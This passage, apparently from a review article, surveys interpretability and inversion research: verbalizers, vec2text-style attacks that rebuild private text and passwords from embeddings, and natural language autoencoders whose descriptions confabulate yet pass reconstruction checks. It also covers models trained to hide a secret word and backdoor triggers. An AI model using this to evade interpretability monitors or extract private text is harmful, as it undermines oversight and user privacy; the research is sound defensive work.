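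One of the two methods tested, Patchscopes, copies one of the target's activations into a verbalizer with no extra training while the verbalizer processes a prompt such as "The official currency of x". The other, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), trains a verbalizer to answer questions about the target's activations from every position at one layer. In the main tests, the target and the verbalizer started as copies of the same model.

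#### Benchmarks that need no activations

Earlier studies had tested verbalizers on six kinds of factual question. For example, the target might read a phrase about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin, and the verbalizer would have to name the country's currency from the target's activations. Other questions asked which sport an athlete played or which company made a product. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the original phrase and the question, with no activations. Average accuracy over the six tasks was:

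| Reader | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The text-only reader did at least as well on average as either verbalizer. Patchscopes did worst, even though it was allowed one attempt per layer of the verbalizer and only one had to be right. A verbalizer could succeed by learning the country from the activations and supplying the currency itself, so these benchmarks cannot show that it read the currency from the activations.

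#### Rebuilding the text first

Li and colleagues next tested whether activations hold enough of the text for a verbalizer to answer in this way. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct text from activations at layer 15. Given the activations from every position, the model reproduced the benchmark phrases almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in short word sequences.

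They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model along with the question. The model averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. It did worse than LIT on athletes' sports, 0.76 against 0.84, and better on the countries that foods come from, 0.59 against 0.45. A method that only reconstructed the text internally and answered from it would therefore get the same average score as LIT, though the test doesn't prove that LIT works this way.

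#### Facts about invented people

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and trained only the target on biographies and interviews that gave each person's country and favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game. The target then read only "My name is" and a person's name, and the verbalizer had to state the facts about that person from the target's activations.

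They made three versions of the facts. In the first, the facts suited the name, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In the second, they shuffled the facts, and Aziz came from France and liked skiing. In the third, everything was made up, and Gravos Brixuna of Veloria played Zephyrball. For Llama, accuracy on the person's country was:

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
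|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible facts | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled facts | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Made-up names and facts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT seemed to read the country well when the name was enough to guess it, and failed otherwise. The target model had learned much of the made-up information. When completing sentences about these people, it got 50 to 92 percent of the answer tokens right, depending on the type of fact.

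The wrong answers also suggest that LIT was guessing. When LIT read the activations of a target trained on the shuffled facts, 94 percent of LIT's answers about country matched the plausible version of the facts, which the target had never learned. LIT would typically have answered that Aziz came from Pakistan, although the target had learned that he came from France.

Patchscopes appeared to do better on some shuffled facts, scoring 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games. But a text-only model scored 0.19 on both when Li and colleagues gave it the same number of attempts, so multiple attempts explain most of the apparent success.

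They also tested the reverse case by training the verbalizer on information about made-up people that the target lacked. A verbalizer that reported only information from the target should have scored zero, but LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the type of fact. The wording of the question could also override the activations. In one example about the New Zealand coin, the question included the false claim that the currency must be the shekel, and LIT's answer repeated it.

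The zeros for made-up facts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the target was processing only a name, which didn't require it to retrieve the person's favourite drink. In a larger set of made-up people, with at most ten possible answers for each type of fact, linear probes trained on 160 people identified the facts about 40 others only 18 to 38 percent of the time. The activations may have held little information that any of these readers could use.

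### Tests that rule out the reader's help

Li and colleagues suggest testing verbalizers on facts that only the target has learned, either because researchers trained them into it or because they date from after the verbalizer's training. They also suggest using inputs on which the two models give different answers, to see whether the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations. A description can match an activation closely and still fail such a test, so natural language autoencoders, which check a description by rebuilding the activation from it, need these tests too.

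A probe needs a somewhat different test because any information it adds comes from its training labels. To rule out this source, researchers need a text-only baseline and test cases whose structure differs from the training cases, preferably including some where the obvious clues suggest the wrong answer.

The Othello probe, Choo and colleagues' probes on requests with misleading words, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's emphasis probe, and Villuri and colleagues' logic probe all meet at least part of this standard. Villuri and colleagues' probes of conclusions that the models wrote themselves do not, since they did no better than visible features of the text.

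For verbalizers, the best evidence comes from facts that exist only in the target's weights. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on about a million examples, including tasks that required predicting the text before or after a set of activations. They then rebuilt the test with 100 invented people and shuffled facts. Accuracy for the open models rose from about 5 percent without training to about 14 percent with it. Many answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so a fixed guess would rarely have been right. A version built on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent, although the larger mixture of training tasks made no clear difference there.

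Karvonen and colleagues also used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Their verbalizer named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used activations. The word was not in the prompt, and the verbalizer had not been trained on activations from these models. Most of its answers were wrong, but neither the text nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can easily explain how often it was right.

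Another of their tests less clearly rules out the possibility that the verbalizer supplied some of the information. The target followed a secret instruction written in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits, and the verbalizer identified the instruction 59 percent of the time. But the encoded instruction was in the prompt, so the verbalizer might have recovered it from the activations and decoded it itself.

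## How much text can be rebuilt from a single vector

SipIt recovers a prompt exactly, but it needs the hidden state at every position. When working from a single vector, researchers have come closest to full recovery with embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector. Search systems compare embeddings to find passages on a subject, and companies often store them with outside database providers, believing that nobody can turn them back into text.

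### Guess, embed, correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested that belief with a method called vec2text. The attacker holds an embedding and can submit texts to the encoder, the model that produced it, but cannot see the encoder's weights. The attack uses two trained models of about 235 million parameters each:

1. The first model turns the embedding into a guess at the text.
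2. The attacker submits the guess to the encoder and gets back the guess's own embedding.
3. The second model, the corrector, receives the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two and the words of the guess. It then writes a new guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times. A stronger version keeps several guesses in each round and drops those whose embeddings are furthest from the target.

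The distance measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The table follows a sentence about the artist Nabo Gass, whose name was right from the first guess:

| Guess | Date of birth | Birthplace | Description | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | an artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | a German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
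| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | the same | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | the same | 1.00 |

The last correction added a comma after "August", which made the sentence exact.

Morris and colleagues ran the main test on 32-token Wikipedia passages, using an encoder called GTR-base that turns each passage into a vector of 768 numbers. None of the first guesses matched the original text exactly, but after 50 rounds, the stronger version of the method had recovered 92 percent of the passages exactly.

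Most of that success depends on embedding each guess. In a version that kept one guess per round, the corrector reached 52 percent exact matches after 50 rounds, but only 4.2 percent without the embeddings of its own guesses. The first guess hardly mattered, since starting from random tokens gave almost the same result. The corrector has learned common patterns of English, but the encoder checks every guess, so there is less reason than with a verbalizer to suspect that the text comes from the model's training instead of the vector.

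Vec2text was much less accurate on longer texts. With OpenAI's ada-002 encoder, whose vectors have 1,536 numbers, it exactly recovered 60.9 percent of web passages of about 32 tokens but 8 percent of passages of about 81 tokens. The longer reconstructions still contained most of the right words, with an F1 of 84.

### The 2025 reproduction

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the attack with the original trained models. The main results held: the researchers exactly recovered 94 percent of the 32-token passages from GTR-base and 8.1 percent of the 81-token passages from ada-002. On several collections unlike the training data, they scored well below the original results, and they attribute the gap to differences in model versions and sample sizes.

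Morris and colleagues trained separate models to invert ada-002 embeddings of short and long passages, but released only the one for long passages. When Seputis and colleagues applied it to 32-token passages, it recovered 4.8 percent of them exactly, compared with 60.9 percent for the unreleased short-passage model. Both tests used the same encoder and the same source of passages, so presumably the embeddings held about as much information in each, and the difference came from the inversion models.

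Seputis and colleagues also tested the same model on leaked passwords. It recovered 36 percent of easy ones, such as "mafia4", 22 percent of medium ones and 4 percent of hard ones. The easy passwords averaged only 3.5 tokens, so their length can't have been the obstacle. The model may have struggled because it had learned to write web passages.

Both teams tested defences. When Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in the embedding, search quality fell by about 2 percent, while BLEU, the word-overlap score, fell to 13 percent of its original value. Seputis and colleagues saw the same trend and found that rounding each number to 8 bits had a similar effect. On one collection of arguments, rounding cut BLEU from 59.1 to 19.0 without changing search quality.

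These defences make vec2text less accurate, but that doesn't prove they remove the wording from the embedding. The vec2text models were trained only on clean embeddings, and Morris and colleagues note that training on noisy ones might improve reconstruction.

### Inversion without a trained inverter

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, removed the need to train a new inverter for every encoder. In their method, ZSinvert, an ordinary language model proposes 30 likely next tokens for each unfinished text. ZSinvert then embeds the extended texts and keeps the 30 closest to the target vector. In the first search, the model is prompted to tell a story. In later searches, it is prompted for a sentence similar to the best result so far. A correction model then merges the results into one text. Zhang and colleagues trained this model once, on texts rebuilt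 from one encoder's embeddings, and reused it on three other encoders.

ZSinvert recovers roughly half the words of a 32-token passage, with an F1 between 50 and 60 for the four encoders. Noise of 0.01 made almost no difference, lowering F1 for GTR-base from 54.4 to 53.8. The gist of a passage therefore survives noise that makes vec2text fail. The test can't show whether the exact wording also survives, because ZSinvert produces loose paraphrases even from clean embeddings.

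Part of the score also comes from what the model rebuilding the text learned in training. For GTR-base, the correction model raised F1 from 31.8 to 54.4, but cosine similarity to the target fell from 0.94 to 0.87. The correction model does not receive the vector. It was trained on passages from the same collection as the test passages and could learn their usual wording, which helps it choose likely words without bringing the text closer to the vector.

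*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, a newer attack that needs even less preparation, with no advance training or stolen examples. During its search, a language model writes candidate sentences while the attack learns a linear map from the attacker's own embeddings to the victim's.

### Embeddings from commercial services

In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied vec2text to two encoders that companies sell access to, text-embedding-3-small from OpenAI and mistral-embed from Mistral, with GTR-base for comparison. They tested 800 texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long. The table gives the percentage recovered exactly, apart from capital letters and stray spaces:

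| Kind of text | GTR-base (768 numbers) | Mistral (1,024) | OpenAI (1,536) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about health | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short pieces of program code | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

These rates are best read as a minimum for how much text the embeddings hold. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and kept one guess per round. Their GTR-base scores are far below the 92 percent reported in 2023. They also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, much longer than the test texts, and Seputis and colleagues had found that such a mismatch can ruin recovery.

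The health instructions may have scored high because many medical questions begin the same way ("What are the symptoms of..."), and a model that can predict the opening has less to recover from the vector. Every encoder scored lower on the paraphrases than on the general instructions, though their meanings were the same. Encoders with larger vectors had higher exact-match rates in every row, but the three encoders also differ in design and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

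### Right meaning, wrong details

Under exact match, a reconstruction fails if one word is wrong. Similarity measures give partial credit, so the two scores can differ widely. Elaasar and Lopes report BERTScore, which uses a separate language model to pair each token with the most similar token in the other text, then averages the similarities. Reconstructions of Wikipedia passages from OpenAI's embeddings scored 90.7 out of 100, although only 14.4 percent were exact.

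Suppose the original text is "What dose of ibuprofen is safe for a child who weighs 20 kilos?" and the reconstruction says 30 kilos. This error changes the safe dose, but 12 of the 13 words are right, so the F1 is 92 percent. BERTScore would be even higher, since the two numbers are similar.

Cosine similarity has the same weakness, because developers train encoders to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The second guess about Nabo Gass had the wrong day and town, but its cosine similarity was already 0.99. Small differences between vectors must therefore distinguish one date from another.

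However, names and numbers are not always the first details lost. Morris and colleagues tested 32-token extracts from clinical notes into which other researchers had inserted invented names. Vec2text recovered 89 percent of the full names but only 26 percent of the extracts exactly. Some of its errors were slight misspellings, such as "Arpson" for "Arntson".

Even a poor reconstruction may reveal a secret. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt emails from the energy company Enron and used GPT-4 to check whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. With one encoder, GPT-4 flagged 92 percent of the reconstructions as leaks, although F1 was only 21.6. The test is lenient, because a reconstruction can pass by getting only the email's subject right, but the subject can itself be confidential, as with a colleague's promotion.

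A similarity score also needs a baseline, the score that a fluent but unrelated text would get. Elaasar and Lopes did not test embeddings shuffled between texts, so we can't tell from their results how much of a BERTScore of 90.7 comes from the embedding rather than from fluent English alone.

### One activation of a language model

Developers train embeddings to represent whole texts, whereas a language model's activation at the last token helps predict the next token. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the text can be recovered from that one vector. They used 640,000 Wikipedia passages to train an adapter, a small network that converts the activation into a series of vectors in the format of token embeddings. A second language model, left unchanged, receives these vectors in place of words and writes out the text.

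The next table shows recovery by length. "Words" and "word pairs" are overlap scores from 0 to 1. A language model scored topic on the same scale.

| Tokens | Target model | Words | Word pairs | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| 16 | Llama, 8 billion | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| 32 | Llama, 8 billion | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| 64 | Llama, 8 billion | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
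| 128 | Llama, 3 billion | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 256 | Llama, 3 billion | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The wording fades quickly, but the topic remains fairly clear even at 256 tokens. The word score stops falling after 128 tokens, probably because any two long English texts share many common words.

Errors typically change the details of a sentence but keep its form. For example, when given an activation for a list of 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards, Rep2Text produced a list of 14 films submitted to the 80th.

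Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the second model could contribute by itself. When they trained an adapter on activations paired with unrelated texts, an overlap score that accounts for word order fell from 0.474 to 0.076. Another adapter, trained to produce the right texts with the words in reverse order, still scored 0.410. Fluency in English therefore explains little of the recovery at 16 tokens.

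The best layer for rebuilding text depends on the model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the word score peaked at 0.48 around layers 10 to 15 and fell to 0.40 by layer 30. For Google's Gemma-7B, it rose from 0.45 at layer 4 to 0.64 at layer 26, near the top of the model. That was the highest score of the four models tested. The score can rise with depth because attention can bring in information from earlier tokens at every layer, and it can fall because the model may overwrite information that later layers don't use.

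Using a larger model to reconstruct the text did not improve recovery. On activations from Mistral-7B, a model with 72 billion parameters scored 0.51 and one with 3 billion scored 0.52. More training examples did help, and scores were still rising slowly when Zhao and colleagues stopped at 640,000. The method's recovery of half the words in a 16-token text is therefore not a limit set by the vector.

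### Texts that share an activation

Rep2Text aims to reconstruct the one text behind a vector. *InversionView* (2024) instead collects many texts that produce nearly the same vector. It defines the information in an activation as this set of inputs, so the vector retains only the features that all of them share.

For the homework message from the start, "whats 27 + 31?", suppose the texts that produce nearly the same activation include "26 + 32" and "40 + 18" but no sums that come to 59. Then the activation represents the total and not the two numbers. If the texts include both childish and adult wording, the activation does not represent the user's age. A researcher could learn this from a probe only by first deciding what to look for.

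The experiments in *InversionView* used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. *InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) introduces a more efficient way to generate inputs that produce similar activations, and applies it to models with up to 14 billion parameters.

How much text can be rebuilt from a single vector depends on how close two vectors must be to count as similar. By the injectivity theorem, practically no other prompt gives exactly the same activation, so a tolerance of zero singles out the original prompt. If the tolerance were wide, the texts with similar vectors would share only a topic. A generator used to find these texts may also miss some of them, which would make the vector seem more specific than it is.

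*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) trains the generator by rewarding it directly for how closely its text's activation matches the direction of the target, whether or not the words match the original. On a 27-billion-parameter model, the generated texts reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 on the first attempt and 0.87 for the best of 64 attempts, after subtracting the part that all activations share. The best match in 10 million tokens of web text averaged 0.60.

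The generator recovered themes much better than numbers. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small add-ons that made the model respond to a secret trigger, either a word such as "Norway" or a three-digit code. They gave the generator only the direction in activation space that an add-on uses to detect its trigger. The generator named the trigger word in 69 percent of samples but never named the code. Yet the add-ons for codes responded to their own code on 95 percent of new prompts and to other codes on 0.1 percent. The direction evidently helped to distinguish the right code from others, even though the generator could not recover the code from it.

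### Absent or hard to extract

The vectors in these experiments had enough room for the text, so lack of space does not explain the failures. At 16 bits per number, a GTR-base embedding can hold 12,288 bits, while 32 tokens carry at most about 544 bits and 256 tokens at most about 4,350. Even the larger figure is less than Kuratov and colleagues stored in one vector of 4,096 numbers. A vector with enough room may still store some details only as tiny differences, and a longer text has more details to store.

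The encoder's training objective matters more. Zhao and colleagues ran vec2text on activations from Mistral-7B, using Wikipedia texts of up to 32 tokens. Fifty rounds of correction left BLEU at 15, where it had started. Morris and colleagues had raised BLEU from 32 to 85 on GTR-base embeddings with the same number of rounds. In an embedding space, a better guess usually lies closer to the target, so comparing the two embeddings helps the corrector improve the guess. Zhao and colleagues suggest that last-token activations provide less useful feedback.

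How much text can be rebuilt also depends on how familiar the text is to the model doing the rebuilding. Vec2text was trained on Wikipedia, and its word score on the Mistral activations fell from 0.38 to 0.13 on short clinical summaries, which were unlike anything in that training data. Rep2Text's score fell only from 0.41 to 0.37, so the vectors still contained much of the information that vec2text missed.

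A test with ready-made candidates would separate missing information from information that is hard to extract. The researcher takes two texts that differ in one detail, embeds one of them, adds noise and asks which text the noisy vector came from. The reader doesn't have to write anything. It embeds both candidates and picks the closer one. If the two clean vectors are a distance d apart and the noise on each number has standard deviation σ, then

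chance of a correct choice = Φ(d / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The second guess about Nabo Gass had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the true sentence, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.14 for vectors of length 1. With noise of 0.01, which is enough to cripple vec2text, the formula gives someone who has both versions a practically 100 percent chance of identifying the one with the correct date and town. With noise of 0.1, which makes the embeddings useless for search, the chance would still be 76 percent. Noise of 0.01 would lower the chance to 76 percent only for texts with a cosine similarity of about 0.9999.

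The same test works on activations. For a three-digit code, a researcher who knows the rest of the prompt can run the model on all 1,000 possibilities and compare each resulting vector with the original. If the closest candidate is usually the right one but no trained reader can extract the code, the vector contains the code in a form that is hard to read. If the right candidate matches no better than the others at the given level of noise or rounding, the vector has lost the code for practical purposes, so a better reader would not help.

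## Whether written descriptions of activations can be trusted

Comparing an activation with ready-made candidates works only when a researcher already knows what to look for. A written description could mention something nobody thought to test for, such as a model's prediction that the user is a child. But it is hard to know whether to trust the description, because it can also reflect the training of the verbalizer, the model that wrote it, rather than the activation.

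### Oracles that answer questions

An activation oracle is a verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues make one from a copy of the model whose activations it will read. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" After the oracle's second layer, software scales the activation v to the length of the oracle's own vector h at the placeholder and adds it:

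new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracle then processes the result like any other token and writes an answer.

Besides predicting nearby text, these oracles learned to answer questions about a chatbot's instructions (for instance, to talk like a pirate) and yes-or-no questions about a text. The researchers took the right answers from the text or from existing labels. Nobody has a set of right answers about what a model has concluded about a user, so an oracle can answer such questions only if what it learned from other questions carries over.

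### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that needs no answer key. They developed it at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which has used it to audit new models before release. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study:

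1. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a token embedding and writes a description of it, usually four or five short passages.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector, its estimate of the original activation. It has the same layers as the model under study, up to the one that produced the activation, followed by a learned linear adjustment.

Unmodified copies do these jobs badly. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it was not trained on middle-layer vectors in place of embeddings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at each one. They then train the reconstructor to produce the activation from Claude's summary, and the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, so the verbalizer's first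 descriptions imitate another model's guesses.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which uses no summaries. The verbalizer describes an activation, the reconstructor turns the description back into a vector, and the penalty is the squared distance between that vector and the original. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions with small penalties, while the reconstructor learns to recover the original more closely from the descriptions it receives. A second penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the warm start.

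#### Fraction of variance explained

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the reconstructor's error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers and the data contained two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) for (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.6) for (0, 1), its squared errors are 0.08 and 0.32, which average 0.2. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. A perfect reconstructor would score 1, and one that always returned the mean would score 0.

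After the warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8 for the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested. These scores measure distances between vectors, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean 70 percent of the sentences are true. A fact that shifts an activation only slightly has little effect on the score, just as a wrong date barely changed the embedding of the sentence about Nabo Gass.

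### Why rebuilding looks like a safeguard

If the verbalizer ignored the activation and wrote plausible text, the reconstructor could do no better than return the average activation, and the FVE would be zero. An FVE of 0.7 therefore shows that the description carries a lot of information about the activation.

An NLA also receives no question, so it gets no hint of the answer a researcher expects. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording a question shifted scores by about 10 percent in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented a story about a brand name chosen to stick in people's minds. The researchers think the oracles' narrow training data probably made both problems worse.

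But text can carry information without being true. Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a code in which "Korean history" stood for a child's homework. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as the FVE rose.

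### The developers' own tests

To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing, shuffling or translating the text into French should disrupt a code that depends on exact words or on the order of the passages. All three changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but that also removes ordinary information. These NLAs' descriptions therefore seem to convey information mostly through their plain meaning.

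Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then checked the descriptions' claims about the text the first model had been reading. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly flat throughout training. Most of these false claims, called confabulations, were related to the text's real subject. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

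A deletion test removed one claim at a time from a description and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more than removing false ones, and removing false claims on the right subject worsened it more than removing unrelated ones. These differences appeared only in averages, so the change in reconstruction is weak evidence of whether any single claim is true.

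Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the deletion test measures how close a claim is to the subject, and that true claims are usually close. They say a measure of truth would penalise all false claims equally. This standard is a little too strict, because a sentence that names the wrong Korean chronicle still conveys the country and the kind of text. The reconstructor may be using the true part of a partly false sentence. Either way, training rewards the sentence as a whole, and the false name lowers the score only slightly.

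### Most claims in the released NLAs lack support

Anthropic released NLAs for several open models, which let others repeat the checks. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) split the descriptions into separate claims and used a language model to compare each one with the source text. For all four NLAs tested, the source contradicted or failed to support more than 75 percent of the claims. For example, where one text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description had Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

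The same descriptions were informative enough that a language model, given only a description and ten possible continuations of the source text, picked the right continuation 97 to 99 percent of the time. Hart's description got every name wrong but correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name.

A claim that the source text doesn't support can still be true, because a description might correctly report what the model expects to come next or what it has concluded. The 75 percent figure is therefore an upper estimate of the share of false claims, although invented names account for some of it.

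Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs for three open models. As the FVE rose, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat on Claude. Both results may be right, since the models and checking methods differ, but neither shows that better reconstruction makes descriptions more truthful.

### Identifying an activation and describing it truly

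Šekrst and Geld explain how a false claim can pass the reconstruction test. For example, a description might say that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to identify the activation. If someone replaced the rest with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new words changed the vector rebuilt from the description, regardless of whether the model was doing either thing.

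Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real conversations. The test used the NLA's reconstructor to turn each competing description into a vector, then chose the description whose vector pointed closest to the real activation. Human readers lack this advantage because they can't directly compare a sentence with an activation.

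The identification test compared the NLA's description of an activation with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The NLA's description won all 320 comparisons. The discrimination test compared it with near-copies in which another model had falsified one, two or four claims and kept 96 to 98 percent of the wording. It won only 56 to 64 percent of the time. With one claim changed, it won 60.2 percent of the time, and the 95 percent confidence interval, from 47 to 73 percent, included the 50 percent expected from guessing.

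In one case the rival changed "trademark" to "copyright" and left the rest alone. Edits of this size are almost invisible to the reconstructor because its ordinary error is much larger. The rebuilt vector already pointed about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one word moved it by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to that error, so by Pythagoras the total became roughly

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

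The falsified claims added about 0.06 degrees on average, while light paraphrases that kept every claim intact added 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. An accurate paraphrase can therefore score worse on this measure than a false description that keeps most of the original wording.

The experiment has a weakness that could make the NLA look worse than it is. Denamganaï assumed that the original description was true without checking its individual claims. Lek and colleagues found no support for 93 percent of claims from the released NLA for the same model. Some of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, and even a perfect judge of truth would have had no reason to prefer either. A fairer test would use only claims already confirmed against the conversation.

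Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, avoided this problem by changing the warm start. They first taught an NLA to write implausible statements, then trained it in the usual way. It reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as an ordinary NLA (Denamganaï gives the two FVEs as 0.68 and 0.70), although 99.3 percent of its statements were still implausible. Reinforcement learning had lowered the ordinary NLA's own share of plausible statements from 21 to 7.6 percent. A researcher therefore can't tell from a high FVE which kind of NLA produced a description.

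### How far quotation alone can go

The reconstructor contains a copy of the model's lower layers, so in principle it could recompute the activation if the description quoted the whole prompt. Such a description would be accurate but reveal nothing the model had computed from the prompt. NLA descriptions are limited to under 500 tokens, so they can't quote a long prompt in full, but they can quote the part that matters most.

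In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested how well activations can be reconstructed from a short quotation alone. Their reconstructor received only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, and reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that read the activations at 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8, and its longest word-for-word quotations averaged 11.2 tokens. Copying could therefore account for most of this NLA's score, and information about earlier text could account for the rest. For the ordinary NLA, which reads one position, the longest quotations averaged only 2.8 tokens.

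Denamganaï also cites Audrey Anurin, who found that the released NLAs largely summarise the preceding text. One model's reconstructor could use descriptions written for another model's activations, though with some loss of accuracy. This suggests that the descriptions are not mainly about what is peculiar to one model's processing.

There is some evidence that descriptions of activations go beyond the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. They asked in 32 ways, and for almost every wording Qwen guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, which it could not have done if the descriptions only quoted the text.

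The descriptions made information about the author's background usable to Qwen, but the experiment can't show whether Qwen or the verbalizer inferred it. The verbalizer could have learned to make such inferences during the warm start, from examples in which another Claude model had read texts and written down the features most useful for predicting what came next. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read the text alone, so the text contained clues that a stronger model could use.

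The FVE was also a poor guide to how useful the descriptions were in these tests. Every score improved in the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how Qwen solved mathematics problems, even though reconstruction kept improving.

### Proposed repairs

The most direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that compared each description with the text and with likely continuations. Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague, since a sentence like "an academic event, likely at a university" is hard to get wrong. Using it only for the last 50 rounds made claims about the text substantially more accurate without much extra vagueness. But the judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them. The training may improve those claims indirectly,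 or it may just make the rest of the description more believable.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Suppose activations can point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly says that one lies on the east–west line. This rules out half the possibilities, but the average of east and west is zero, like the average of all four directions. The reconstructor's best single guess therefore doesn't improve, and the description earns no reward. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the description tells the reconstructor that the activation points east, and so earns a reward.

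The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support:

| Model | Released NLA | Lek and colleagues' rerun | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | not available | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The Flow-NLA descriptions were about as useful for answering questions as those from the reruns. Most of their claims remained unsupported, and the new reward still doesn't check any claim against the source.

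Denamganaï proposes training NLAs on pairs of true and falsified descriptions, so that the difference between "trademark" and "copyright" would affect the reward. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) proposes training the model under study so that a freshly fitted linear probe can check individual claims about its activations. This check would not depend on the verbalizer, but it would work only for models trained this way and for facts with labels to fit a probe.

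### What a reader can learn to leave out

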